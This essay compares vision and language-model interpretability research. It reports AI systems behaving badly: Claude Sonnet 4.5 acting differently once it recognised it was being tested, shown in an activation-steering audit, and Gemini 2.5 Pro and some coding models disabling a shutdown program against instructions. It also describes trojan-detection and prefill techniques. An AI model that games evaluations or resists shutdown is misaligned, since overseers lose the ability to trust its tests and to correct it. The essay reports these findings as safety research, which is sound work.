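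The cases above are a biased sample, because people remember ideas that carried over and forget the ones that didn't. A fair test would start with a list of claims about image models that nobody has checked on language models. Researchers would write down in advance what each claim predicts and what would count as failure, then test them all and publish every result.

As with tests of methods, small language models are the natural comparison. Finding that 10 of 20 claims from image models are true of a large language model would be little reason to study image models if 10 of 20 claims from small language models were also true of it and took the same resources to produce. Ideally, different people would propose the two sets of claims, and the people checking them wouldn't know which set a claim came from. Otherwise a researcher who had spent years on InceptionV1 might interpret an ambiguous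 result generously.

The study by Kravets and colleagues comes close to this in some respects, since it carries labels from one kind of data to the other and measures how often they fit. But it goes from language to images, and it trains the connection to make the labels fit. Its results also give a reason not to generalise from one model. In the Gemma family of language models, signals from pictures came to resemble signals from text in the later layers even without the special training, but this didn't happen in the Llama model they tested. A fair test would therefore need several image models and several language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the underlying question, which lessons depend on the architecture and which are general, as a promising research direction.

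## Whether images lie closer to the world that matters

Most people who defend vision interpretability treat image models as practice for language models, so their case depends on the lessons carrying over. The alignment researcher John Wentworth went further at the end of 2024, writing that interpretability researchers should mostly study image networks and calling the field's focus on language models "a mistake". He thinks image networks are better for learning how a network's internals relate to things outside it, such as people and dogs.

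*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) outlines the plan that this view belongs to. Researchers would first understand abstraction and agency well enough for interpretability to work and keep working on new systems. Then they would look through an AI's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal, and direct the AI's own search for solutions at it. The plan fails if nobody can tell what an internal concept refers to in the world.

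### Summaries that any observer would use

Wentworth mostly studies natural abstraction, the idea that some ways of summarising the world are so useful that very different minds would arrive at them. One example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their speeds, so her detailed knowledge soon becomes useless. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help her predict what the gas will do. A superintelligence would face the same limit, because it comes from how gases behave.

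He and a colleague tried to make this precise with what they call natural latents. Roughly, a summary Λ of two parts of a system, A and B, is a natural latent if an observer can work out Λ from either part alone and if, once she knows Λ, neither part helps her predict the other:

P(A, B | Λ) = P(A | Λ) × P(B | Λ)

The same idea applies to pictures. If a tree hides the middle of a dog in a photograph, an observer can work out the colour of the coat from the head on one side or the tail on the other. Once she knows that colour, looking at the head hardly improves her guess about the colour of the tail.

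A network that learns to fill in missing parts of photographs would benefit from representing coat colour. Wentworth hopes to reason in the other direction, from what networks represent to which summaries are natural. He would train networks on data from physical systems, "images or video, ideally", work out what they represent and how, repeat this with other designs and datasets, and look for what the networks have in common.

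### The dog and the word "dog"

The argument for images has two premises. The first is that what matters is how a network's internals relate to physical things. Wentworth cares whether an AI kills people, and cares about what it writes mainly as a clue to that. The second is that pixels relate to physical things more simply than words do. If both are true, researchers should find it easier to work out how a network's internals relate to physical things by studying images.

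If a researcher finds a statistical relationship between "human" and "dog" in a language model, she has to know how people come to write about dogs, including in novels, jokes and insults, before she can learn anything from it about actual humans and dogs. A relationship between people and dogs in an image generator trained on photographs shows more directly where dogs tend to be when people are nearby. Before she can study dogs in the image generator, she has to understand the simpler patterns that make up a dog in a picture, which Wentworth counts as an advantage.

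One commenter replied that the subject matter makes little difference to most of what interpretability researchers are trying to do. Researchers want to know, for example, why networks divide their work among separate parts or how networks learn from examples in a prompt, and the answers are presumably much the same for images and text. The commenter wouldn't use a made-up world, because networks might work differently there, but thought that photographs and internet text both reflect the real one. The commenter did agree that language models suit Wentworth's own question less well.

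A comment on the 2025 update gives an example of what such a general law might look like. Networks learn in small steps, each of which has to improve their answers. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, the network can only stumble on it, and the number of steps grows roughly as

e^(1000c)

where c depends on the training method. If the network can instead learn the solution in pieces of at most 50 parts, each of which helps a little, the number grows as e^(50c). With c = 0.1, that is the difference between about 10⁴³ steps and about 150. The commenter had not worked the law out properly or tested it.

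These formulas are the same whether the network learns from pictures or words, but whether a solution divides into small, useful pieces depends on what the network is learning. Recognising dogs probably divides well, since detecting fur helps even before the network can detect ears. So a general law of learning can have different consequences depending on the patterns in the data, and Wentworth complains that researchers know too little about those patterns. He thinks sparse features, the kind SAEs look for, are one common pattern among many.

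The same commenter objected that interpretability researchers are far from being able to tell whether an AI will kill us. Wentworth agreed, and blamed this largely on the focus on language models, which lets researchers describe a network's internals without relating them to the world. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits his description, because it explains in detail how the model counts characters, and a character count is a property of the text rather than of the world.

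Wentworth also worries that findings about today's networks will lose relevance. If a developer moves from a model that writes single answers to one that in effect simulates a society talking, the relationship between the text and its effects on the world changes. Dogs and gases stay the same, so knowledge of natural abstractions should outlast any one kind of model. This is a good reason to study the world's patterns, but it doesn't make findings about how today's image networks work any more likely to last.

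### Is text the cleaner starting point?

Other commenters thought the reverse of Wentworth, that text lies closer than images to the world that matters. A photograph is a grid of colour values that depend on the camera's angle and the light as well as the scene. Text is compact and already organised by human concepts. Someone deciding where to sit can use the sentence "That is a chair" immediately, but can't use a list of pixel values until somebody has worked out that it shows a chair.

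Wentworth answered that how perception becomes concepts is one of the main things researchers need to understand, and perhaps the main one. Someone who writes "chair" has already turned what they saw into a concept, so a researcher who starts with text can't watch that happen. A commenter who agreed with him added that many of the simplest concepts are nouns, which a language model receives ready-made as tokens.

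This answer is strong if the aim is to learn how concepts form from raw data, but text leaves more for a model to work out than the answer implies. In "Rex had dug up the roses again", no token means "dog", so a language model has to infer that Rex is a dog from the name and the digging. Researchers can study how it makes that inference.

Images also leave out much of the information that alignment research needs. A photograph of someone giving an injection may look the same whether the syringe contains medicine or poison, and whether or not the patient agreed. The word "poison" indicates poison far better than any arrangement of pixels does. Words have a simpler relationship than pixels to harm, consent and ownership, though pixels may well have the simpler relationship to dogs and chairs.

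A reader of the 2025 update raised the related objection that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a mind like ours. If so, an AI wouldn't arrive at them just by modelling the world, and they would be hard to find among its concepts. The objection applies to the whole plan, whichever data researchers use, but images seem an especially unlikely place to find such concepts. Researchers could still use an image network to learn how to look for them in another model.

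Even for visible things, an image is only indirect evidence about the world. InceptionV1's curve neurons respond as readily to a computer-drawn arc as to the rim of a real cup. DINOv2's concepts for distance respond to cues such as shadows and perspective lines, which a painter can fake on a flat canvas. Researchers who identify such a cue still have to find out when it tracks real distance. They can check this by rendering scenes in 3D software, where they know every distance. It is hard to think of an equally simple check for text.

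### Four months on an image editor

Wentworth and his colleague tested their theory in late 2023 and early 2024 by trying to build an image editor. They tried to find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let the user change them. If natural latents match human concepts better than what earlier editors changed, the edits should feel like changing things in the scene, such as moving one person's head while leaving everything else in place.

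They tried the easiest and crudest option at every step. They thought this probably wouldn't be enough, but expected to learn from the failure. After three to four months the editor didn't work very well, and they had learned little about why. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake".

He had been happier with an earlier experiment on a small network that generated handwritten digits. By his account, the two experiments succeeded about equally well, but he expected more of the later one. With the digits, he had been satisfied if anything moved in a natural way.

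The editor's failure is weak evidence against studying images. A crude implementation of a sound theory could easily fail, and other researchers have since steered the content of generated pictures by changing SAE features inside the image generator. But they didn't need natural latents to do it. The editor was meant to show that starting from the world's patterns gives better control than existing methods, and Wentworth still lacks that evidence.

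By the end of 2024, Wentworth and his colleague were working on another project with an image generator. A year later they were focused mainly on finding the next piece of theory. Wentworth describes the approach of looking inside trained networks as "much more wide open" than the approach that starts from physical systems such as gases. He lists several mathematical tools that may help, but says none of them addresses the central question of how a network comes to represent structure in the world.

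One reader thought the theory of natural latents had been developed too early, from too few examples. It seemed to this reader to lump together things as different as one particular tree and the category of trees. That distinction is elementary in formal semantics, the study of how language carries meaning, and the reader came to appreciate it by studying words. Language may make the difference easier to notice than images do, because "this tree" and "trees" are different expressions, while a photograph of a tree could stand for either.

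### Concepts without names

The commenter on Joseph's post who favoured image models for their small size also thought that language models seem easier to understand than they are. Researchers who study text tend to start with a concept they already have a word for. In one well-known study, researchers looked for the circuit that completes sentences like "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with "Anna". Grammarians call Anna the indirect object, so the researchers knew what to look for.

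The commenter invented the word "frobnoloid" for a concept that is useful to a network but that people have never named. Nobody would look for a frobnoloid circuit, and if an SAE turned up a frobnoloid feature, researchers might call it uninterpretable and blame the method or the model. The commenter expects that much of language models' ability comes from such concepts, and that researchers would have to confront them sooner if they studied image generators. Anyone can see that a generator has got the light on wet stone right, but few people could list what it had to learn to do so.

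Image networks can have features with no ordinary name, such as InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and the "rabbit elsewhere" concept, which Fel and colleagues had to make up a name for. Familiar words can also mislead people who study text. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in random directions of BERT.

But researchers can lose this advantage if they study images through concepts that people have already named. Kravets and colleagues borrowed their labels from text, and Klotz and colleagues scored SAEs against attributes that already had names. Both approaches are sensible, but they make it harder to notice unnamed concepts. Such concepts also turn up in text. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found character-count features in a language model.

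To test whether images contain more of these concepts than text does, researchers could take the features that most affect each model's output and ask people to predict which new inputs activate each feature and to describe the feature in words. A frobnoloid would be a feature that people predict well but describe in conflicting ways. If image models had many more of them than language models, the commenter would be right about where to look.

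Joseph went further and suggested that language may be a special case among kinds of data, whereas people in the field often treat the other kinds as extensions of language. She compared language to ordinary algebra, which deals with numbers, and data in general to abstract algebra, which deals with anything that obeys certain rules. Language divides up the world in ways that suit a particular culture. Bees see ultraviolet light and turtles navigate by magnetic fields, and a future AI might have senses that people have no words for.

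Joseph illustrates how a fixed vocabulary limits a model with a vision transformer that had 1,000 labels and classified a picture of children playing with a lion as "abaya", a kind of robe. She is interested in models like DINO, which learn from pictures without labels or captions. These models may be free of some human biases but harder for people to understand. She called these ideas intuitions she had yet to formalise.

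Her analogy supports studying many kinds of data more than it supports studying images. Mathematicians arrived at abstract algebra by finding what many different systems, including numbers, had in common. By the same reasoning, interpretability researchers should compare text, images, sound, proteins and weather data. Images are among the least alien of these because people are good at seeing. That is also why image features seemed easy to check, and people can check less by looking as a model's data become stranger.

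### Do image and language models end up alike?

If natural abstraction is right, networks that learn about the same world from different data should come to represent it in similar ways. Huh and others proposed a similar idea in 2024, the "Platonic representation hypothesis". They argue that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some are trained on images and others on text.

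Their main test across images and text compared which things each model treats as similar. They took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations. A pair of models scores

(average number of neighbours in common) / 10

so a score of 1 means that they agree on every neighbour, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the scores rose only to about 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and others left it open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

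In 2026, Gröger and others found that common measures of convergence tend to give larger networks higher scores, whether or not the networks are really similar. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of activations, but agreement about near neighbours remained, including between images and text.

That agreement may still be coarse. If only a dozen of a thousand pictures show dogs, two models can agree on a dog's nearest neighbours just by telling dogs from everything else. With a million pictures, a spaniel's ten nearest neighbours would mostly be other spaniels in similar poses, and the models would agree only if they weighted the same details.

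Huh and others also assume in their mathematical argument that pictures and text carry the same information about the underlying events. They acknowledge that this isn't generally true, since no picture could fully convey a belief in free speech. In their experiments, more detailed captions improved agreement between the models, which suggests that part of the difference comes from what the captions leave out.

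Full convergence would only partly help Wentworth. It would support natural abstraction, and concepts found in image networks would also exist in language models. But researchers could then find the same concepts by starting with language models, so the case for images would depend entirely on their being easier to work with. If the convergence is only partial, image networks may be a good guide to how language models represent dogs but a poor guide to how they represent poison or consent. Neither result would show that the two kinds of network compute their answers in the same way, because two models can both represent a spaniel as similar to a setter while using entirely different circuits.

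## The case that vision work is now a detour

Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, wrote in 2023 that the work on image circuits had helped convince him that people could reverse engineer neural networks. He still guessed that, other things being equal, additional effort should go to language models. He wanted to understand networks well enough to help align a system with human-level abilities, and he thought such a system was far more likely to have a language model at its core, although he expected it to handle images too.

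Nanda also gave reasons why someone might still study image models. Their circuits seemed to him quite different from those in transformers, so comparing the two could show how much researchers would have to relearn if developers switched to a new kind of network. Nobody can say confidently which kind will reach human level first. Few people had worked on InceptionV1, and they had left many questions open. For example, Nanda suggested saving copies of the network throughout its training to see whether the curve detectors appear suddenly. He also thought that people often do their best research by following their curiosity. He therefore wanted the field to stay varied, even though he would have sent the next researcher to language models.

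### Four premises

The case for leaving images has become stronger since 2023. It has four premises:

1. The serious risks come from AI systems that plan, deceive people and take actions.
2. Image classifiers and image generators do none of these things.
3. Researchers should try their methods where the problem appears, because a method that works elsewhere may fail there.
4. Time and researchers are scarce, so a year that someone spends on images is a year that they don't spend on the systems at risk.

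Few people would dispute the second premise. InceptionV1 outputs a label and SDXL-Turbo outputs a picture, and neither has anything to gain from misleading anyone. (Agents that read a computer's screen are a harder case, because they contain an image network.)

The third premise was hard to act on in 2023, because language models didn't clearly show the problems either. One long-standing worry was that a capable model might behave well only because it recognised a safety test. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, nobody had observed more than minor signs of this before 2025. A chatbot has less of an advantage over an image classifier if neither shows the behaviour researchers want to study.

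The fourth premise depends on how few researchers there are. In July 2025, Nanda told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that mechanistic interpretability had grown to a couple of hundred people. Ten people working on images would be about 5% of them. But Nanda also thought mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Someone who takes the fourth premise seriously might therefore have to leave interpretability altogether, not just move from images to text.

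### What a project has to show

By December 2025, Nanda's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. It wanted more researchers to choose projects by how much they would help advanced AI go well, and to measure their progress.

The team suggests starting with a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help, such as finding the hidden goals of future AI systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so researchers need a proxy task, such as Anthropic's test in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. A proxy task is good if success at it would make researchers more confident about reaching the North Star. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new methods only if these fail.

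The team still allows people to follow their curiosity, but wants them to stop and check after a fixed period, ideally two weeks. By then they should be looking for an objective test of their findings, which can be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change to the model. This is much stricter than Nanda's advice in 2023, when he warned that being too goal-directed could be a mistake.

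Some vision projects would do fairly well by these standards. The hand-written curve neurons, for example, were an objective test of Cammarata and colleagues' account. The account passed, which showed that it was largely true but not that it was useful for safety. Casper and colleagues came closer to a good proxy task when they used twelve trojans to measure whether interpretability tools helped people find a hidden flaw.

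Both projects do worse on the team's advice about which models to study. The team recommends settings that resemble important aspects of future systems, such as models that reason in writing before they answer and models in public use that have deceived people or cheated on tasks. It leaves out toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because studying them can too easily produce findings about quirks that don't generalise. It also leaves out models that researchers have trained to misbehave, at least for open-ended exploration.

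None of the settings the team lists is an image model, and a 2014 classifier is less like today's agents than GPT-2 Small is. The team doesn't rule out work on distant models but holds it to a higher standard. A vision researcher would need a convincing explanation of how the project helps and a task that tests that explanation.

A commenter on the post pointed out a difficulty with this advice. Future systems will differ from current ones, so every task on a current model is a stand-in. For example, researchers can start a model's answer with words like "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This works on current models partly because they don't check for it. To learn whether the trick will last, researchers could train a model to check for it, and that artificial model might be more informative than a natural one. A more realistic model therefore isn't always the better testbed. But this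 argument does very little for image models, because nobody can train a classifier to suspect that researchers are trying to trick it.

### A model that recognised its tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Researchers found that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and that it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

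To get around this, they used activation steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They took two prompts, one saying that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

v = a(test) − a(real user)

Here a stands for the activations that each prompt produces, and the direction v roughly represents "this is a test". The researchers then gave the model the misalignment tests again and subtracted v from its activations:

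new a = a − c × v

where c sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report released with the model, covers how this kind of steering affects the model's behavior in longer conversations and in honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, an online discussion of the report, one reader counted 65 pages on alignment, including 26 on the model's internals. At least one leading developer was therefore using interpretability in its safety checks as well as publishing papers about it.

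The 8% needs careful interpretation because the direction v may contain more than the idea of a test. If it also contains something related to misbehaviour, changing it could cause bad behaviour in a model that would otherwise never misbehave. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. The result also depended on the direction chosen, since changing several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that misaligned behaviour increased only in some cases, and that even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

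People also disagree about how much of the model's good behaviour came from recognising tests. One participant in the online discussion argued that test recognition isn't the main explanation, because some of the test situations could easily come up in real use, so the model can't know that they are tests. Another replied that a scheming model would usually misbehave very rarely, so its good behaviour in such situations tells us little.

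Even with these doubts, the audit supports the third premise. An image classifier doesn't represent the difference between a test and real use, so nobody could have practised this kind of audit on one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out, Nanda stressed that the work had only just become possible even with language models, because earlier ones didn't show the behaviour strongly enough.

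The result also surprised his team, whose members would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept like this one. SAEs did no better than a direction from a single pair of prompts. Someone might have found the same ranking of methods by comparing ways to remove dogs from an image generator's pictures, but they would still have been guessing that the ranking held for the concept "this is a test".

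Researchers have also found things in language models that they weren't looking for. While studying why models make up facts, researchers supervised by Nanda's team came across SAE features that seemed to track whether a model knows anything about the person or thing in a prompt. By changing these features, they could make the model invent answers when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

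Anthropic still used SAEs in its audits in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how the company examined Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features contributed most to the model's behaviour.

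These features are much closer to what alignment researchers worry about than floppy ears are, but their names are easier to misread. A label like "guilt" suggests a great deal about a model, and researchers can't check it by drawing the feature at different angles, as they can with a visual shape. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on real models, both on how accurately they rebuilt the activations and on how well software could explain their features. Researchers can therefore study the right model and still misinterpret it, so the checks that vision researchers learned to make are just as necessary.

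### An agent that resisted shutdown

The first premise is about systems that act. An agent can do something its operators told it not to do, whereas an image classifier can at worst give a wrong label.

When an agent disobeys, people want to know what it was trying to do, whether it represented its actions as forbidden, and whether it would do it again. Studying InceptionV1 gives no practice at answering these questions.

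Nanda's team investigated a case of this kind in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems one at a time on a computer. It received a message saying that the computer would shut it down when it asked for the next problem, but it could find and disable the shutdown program. It sometimes did so, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, and Nanda was worried when he first saw it.

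The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was mostly confused. It had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but it couldn't do both, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every model's behavior.

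Because the model was mostly confused, the case is only weak evidence that agents are dangerous, but it is a better argument for studying why they break instructions. The researchers did that here without looking at activations, so the case gives little reason to move people from studying the internals of image models to those of language models. A vision researcher alarmed by such behaviour might do more good by reading what agents write and running controlled experiments on their prompts. That would still mean leaving vision work, since image classifiers produce no text to read.

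### Disappointments with language models

A researcher who spends a year on images gives up whatever they would have achieved for alignment elsewhere. That loss would be large if interpretability of language models were going very well, but SAEs, the method that attracted the most attention and effort, have disappointed many of the people who worked on them.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who include members of Nanda's team, tested SAEs on a practical task in early 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the ones they had trained the detector on. The standard tool is a linear probe, which adds up a model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples:

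score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A high score means the prompt is probably harmful. An SAE probe uses the same formula but replaces the activations x with the strengths f of a few SAE features. The team hoped that a feature for harmful intent would capture the concept itself, while an ordinary probe might pick up incidental details of the training examples, such as certain words. If so, the SAE probe should have done better on unfamiliar prompts, but it did worse, and the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

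Kantamneni (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion. SAE probes occasionally beat simpler methods on single datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods didn't consistently improve results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in a test on artificial data.

Google DeepMind's team says it learned little from its first months of work on SAEs because it was measuring the wrong thing. It kept reducing the error in the SAEs' reconstructions of a model's activations without knowing how small that error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned much more once it tried to use SAEs for specific tasks. It now considers them good for discovering things nobody expected, but usually worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. In the harmful intent experiments,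 researchers knew the concept and had labelled examples of it for the probes. The negative results therefore show where SAEs are a poor choice, but don't count against using them in audits.

A simple comparison shows what these results mean for vision work. Suppose that a researcher can spend a year on a problem in either kind of model, and that a solution is worth the same however she finds it. She should choose images if

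(chance of success on images) × (chance that the result carries over) > (chance of success on language models)

With invented numbers, if a researcher has a 40% chance of success on images and half of such results carry over to language models, her chance of getting a result that carries over is 20%. Images are the better choice if her chance of success working directly on language models is 15%, but not if it is 30%.

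The SAE results lower the right side of the comparison for anyone who would have worked on SAEs, but they probably lower the left side too, because vision researchers have largely adopted SAEs. Klotz and colleagues' larger SAEs often stopped responding correctly to edited birds, and *Sanity Checks* found problems with SAEs on CLIP. The comparison therefore improves little for someone who would do more SAE work on images. It is more favourable to a researcher who uses drawn or rendered inputs and reads the weights, since the SAE results don't apply to those methods.

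The right side should also include her best option on language models, which needn't be SAEs. Probes and steering directions, which beat SAEs in these tests, were simple methods applied to language models. That is why Nanda's team, disappointed with SAEs, moved to newer language models and easier methods rather than to other kinds of network.

Some critics dismiss the field more broadly. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) mentions the SAE decision and claims that mechanistic interpretability has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disagrees and thinks the number of success stories is growing fast. If the critics are right, their argument applies to image circuits as much as to the rest of the field, so vision researchers can't use it to defend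 their own work.

### Research that nobody can justify in advance

The best defence of vision work may be to reject the demand for a measurable benefit. David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability lab, answered Nanda's team at a conference workshop in December 2025. The written version, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen were grinding lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. Then a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass, and Galileo built a much stronger one. Venice's senators doubled his salary because he could show them ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

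Bau accepts that practical work on deception matters. But he thinks AI has given people a second example of intelligence to study, and that some researchers should use it to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use.

The story shows that curiosity can lead to great discoveries, but not how often it does, since people remember Galileo better than those who looked at something else and found nothing. One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves and hoped the telescope would help settle it. Bau agreed and revised the essay. His examples of curiosity-driven research also make the essay harder to use in defence of vision work. They include how GPT stores facts and how language models represent meanings that don't belong to any one language. Someone with Bau's questions might well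 choose to study language models out of pure curiosity.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more general objection in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. He thinks it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have foreseen how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Ngo also doubts that a long series of practical fixes will reliably make AI safer. Some could backfire, and without a deeper understanding nobody would know beforehand whether the rest would work.

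Rohin Shah, who helped write up the negative SAE results, replied that most progress comes from incremental work. He accepts that such work can do harm, but expects it to reduce risk substantially on average. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and doesn't believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence deeply. But he thinks that practical fixes work only if people get lucky, and that research has to aim at something principled to be reliably good. To him, mechanistic interpretability seems to be one of roughly two areas of AI safety that meet this standard.

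Nanda's team concedes that some people should do basic science, though its members disagree about how much the field needs. They expect it to attract too many people because researchers enjoy it, so they want the next person to do something more practical. They also admit that it's hard to tell how many people still work on complete reverse engineering.

Gao (2025) defends that ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, comparing practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the resulting picture may be misleading. Complete understanding would be like using a debugger that shows everything the program is doing, and finding that several of your assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when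 it will stop working.

A commenter replied that no one could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much of the world's detail. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but points to measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the group trained new models that were easier to interpret instead of explaining an existing one.

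Gao's next target is an understandable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. So the people who still want to reverse engineer whole networks are mostly not going back to images either. They accept half of the argument for InceptionV1, that researchers can learn from small, harmless models, but they chose models that process text.

Gao's point about future systems is more compatible with vision work. If nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, researchers should value findings that hold for very different kinds of network, and they can't identify those by studying only one kind. Google DeepMind's team answers that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, and that it is hard to predict what will carry over to other kinds of system. But the team thinks people who expect a big change could reasonably work on topics that have stayed relevant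 for years and across architectures, such as superposition. Gorton and Lewis's work on adversarial examples fits that description, and it would fit better if someone repeated it on a language model.

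## Where seeing is part of the system at risk

Leading chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, some agents operate a computer from screenshots, and robots rely on cameras. An image network inside such a system can help cause harm without having any goals. For example, if it represents a child as a coat stand, the rest of the system will plan as if the child were a coat stand. People who call image models a detour overlook this role when they compare chatbots and agents with networks like InceptionV1, which only label photographs.

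Many of these systems have three parts. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns a picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the picture. An adapter, which can be as simple as a single layer of weights, converts those vectors into the form the language model takes. The language model then processes them together with the vectors for the words in the prompt.

### Joseph's argument and the fusion plants

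In March 2024, Joseph argued that expanding vision interpretability research was crucial for safety. New models such as Gemini and Claude 3 handled images as well as text, and she expected any AI with general human-level abilities to do the same. But research on the internals of image networks lagged far behind similar research on language models.

One reader of her post thought that studying several kinds of model was a reasonable way to spread bets, but objected to the word "crucial". The reader said mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet done anything useful for any task on any kind of data, and compared it to fusion power. Many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but nobody would tell today's fusion engineers that they must also study building plants outside the United States, because they first have to get one plant to work. The reader agreed that researchers should check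 whether images pose an additional obstacle, but saw no reason to expect methods that solve the problem for language to fail on images.

Joseph mostly agreed and said the comment might change how she presented the project. Another participant replied that interpretability had already explained how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. The reader doubted this, and a third participant said the known circuits seemed to explain much of this ability but left a lot unclear.

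The reader's premise is weaker now than it was in 2024. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering the model's activations revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. This is a modest use, but it makes the question of images more practical, because developers who rely on such tools need to know whether they still work on screenshots.

Joseph became a visiting researcher at Meta and moved further from the reader's position. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (2024), she wrote that she was "pretty bearish" on prioritising language models over other kinds. She and the reader agree that future systems will take in images, but they disagree about whether images bring problems that tools for language can't solve.

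### What the language part can't recover

Write x for the picture, t for the text of the prompt, E for the encoder, A for the adapter and L for the language model. The system's output is then

output = L(A(E(x)), t)

If the encoder turns two different pictures into the same vectors, everything after the encoder is the same for both, so no tool that reads only the language model can distinguish them.

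Suppose a household robot hands a knife to a small child. If its language model represented the child as an adult, the error happened between the camera and the language model. If it represented the child as a child, the vision encoder worked correctly and the error came later. A researcher can tell these cases apart by examining only the language model, as long as her tools can interpret signals that come from images. She needs to study the encoder only in the first case, to find out why it misrepresented the child as an adult.

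This division is less clear in systems without a separate encoder. Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, converts images into tokens and processes them in the same transformer as text. Its developers trained that transformer on both from the start, so studying it involves studying vision and language together.

### Features that respond to words and pictures

In 2021, Goh and others at OpenAI examined the image network of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, and pictures of the written word "spider". The researchers called such neurons "multimodal". But the network received the written word as pixels, so the finding is about how the network processes images of text. It doesn't show that the same neuron responds to typed text, which CLIP processes in a separate network.

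These neurons were also easy to oversimplify if researchers looked only at their strongest responses. Joseph recounts that one represented Donald Trump at some activation levels and LGBTQ themes at others.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) is better evidence about systems that combine text and images. The company used only text to train SAEs on a middle layer of the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of the bridge. Another, for hidden backdoors in computer code, responded to pictures of devices with concealed cameras. If that is typical, a tool built from text could detect a dangerous concept in a picture without anyone having studied the image encoder. But these examples were selected, so they don't show what share of text features also respond to pictures.

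Feng, Bisht and colleagues (2024) got a similar result on LLaVA-Gemma-2b, a small open model. They report that their SAE, also trained only on text, accurately identified features when the model processed pictures. They could also intervene on those features and observe how the model's behaviour changed.

Anthropic found visual features even when the input contained no image. Willison (2025) describes its work on drawings made of text, either arranged keyboard characters or SVG code, which specifies shapes and positions. One feature was active on the eyes of a face made of characters, the eyes of a face in SVG code, and the word for eyes in several languages. Code for a circle activated this feature only inside a larger structure that activated features for a face. When the researchers gave the "smile" feature a negative strength, the model turned a smiling face into a frowning one. So people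 can use tools for language to study part of how a model represents visual layout, without a vision encoder.

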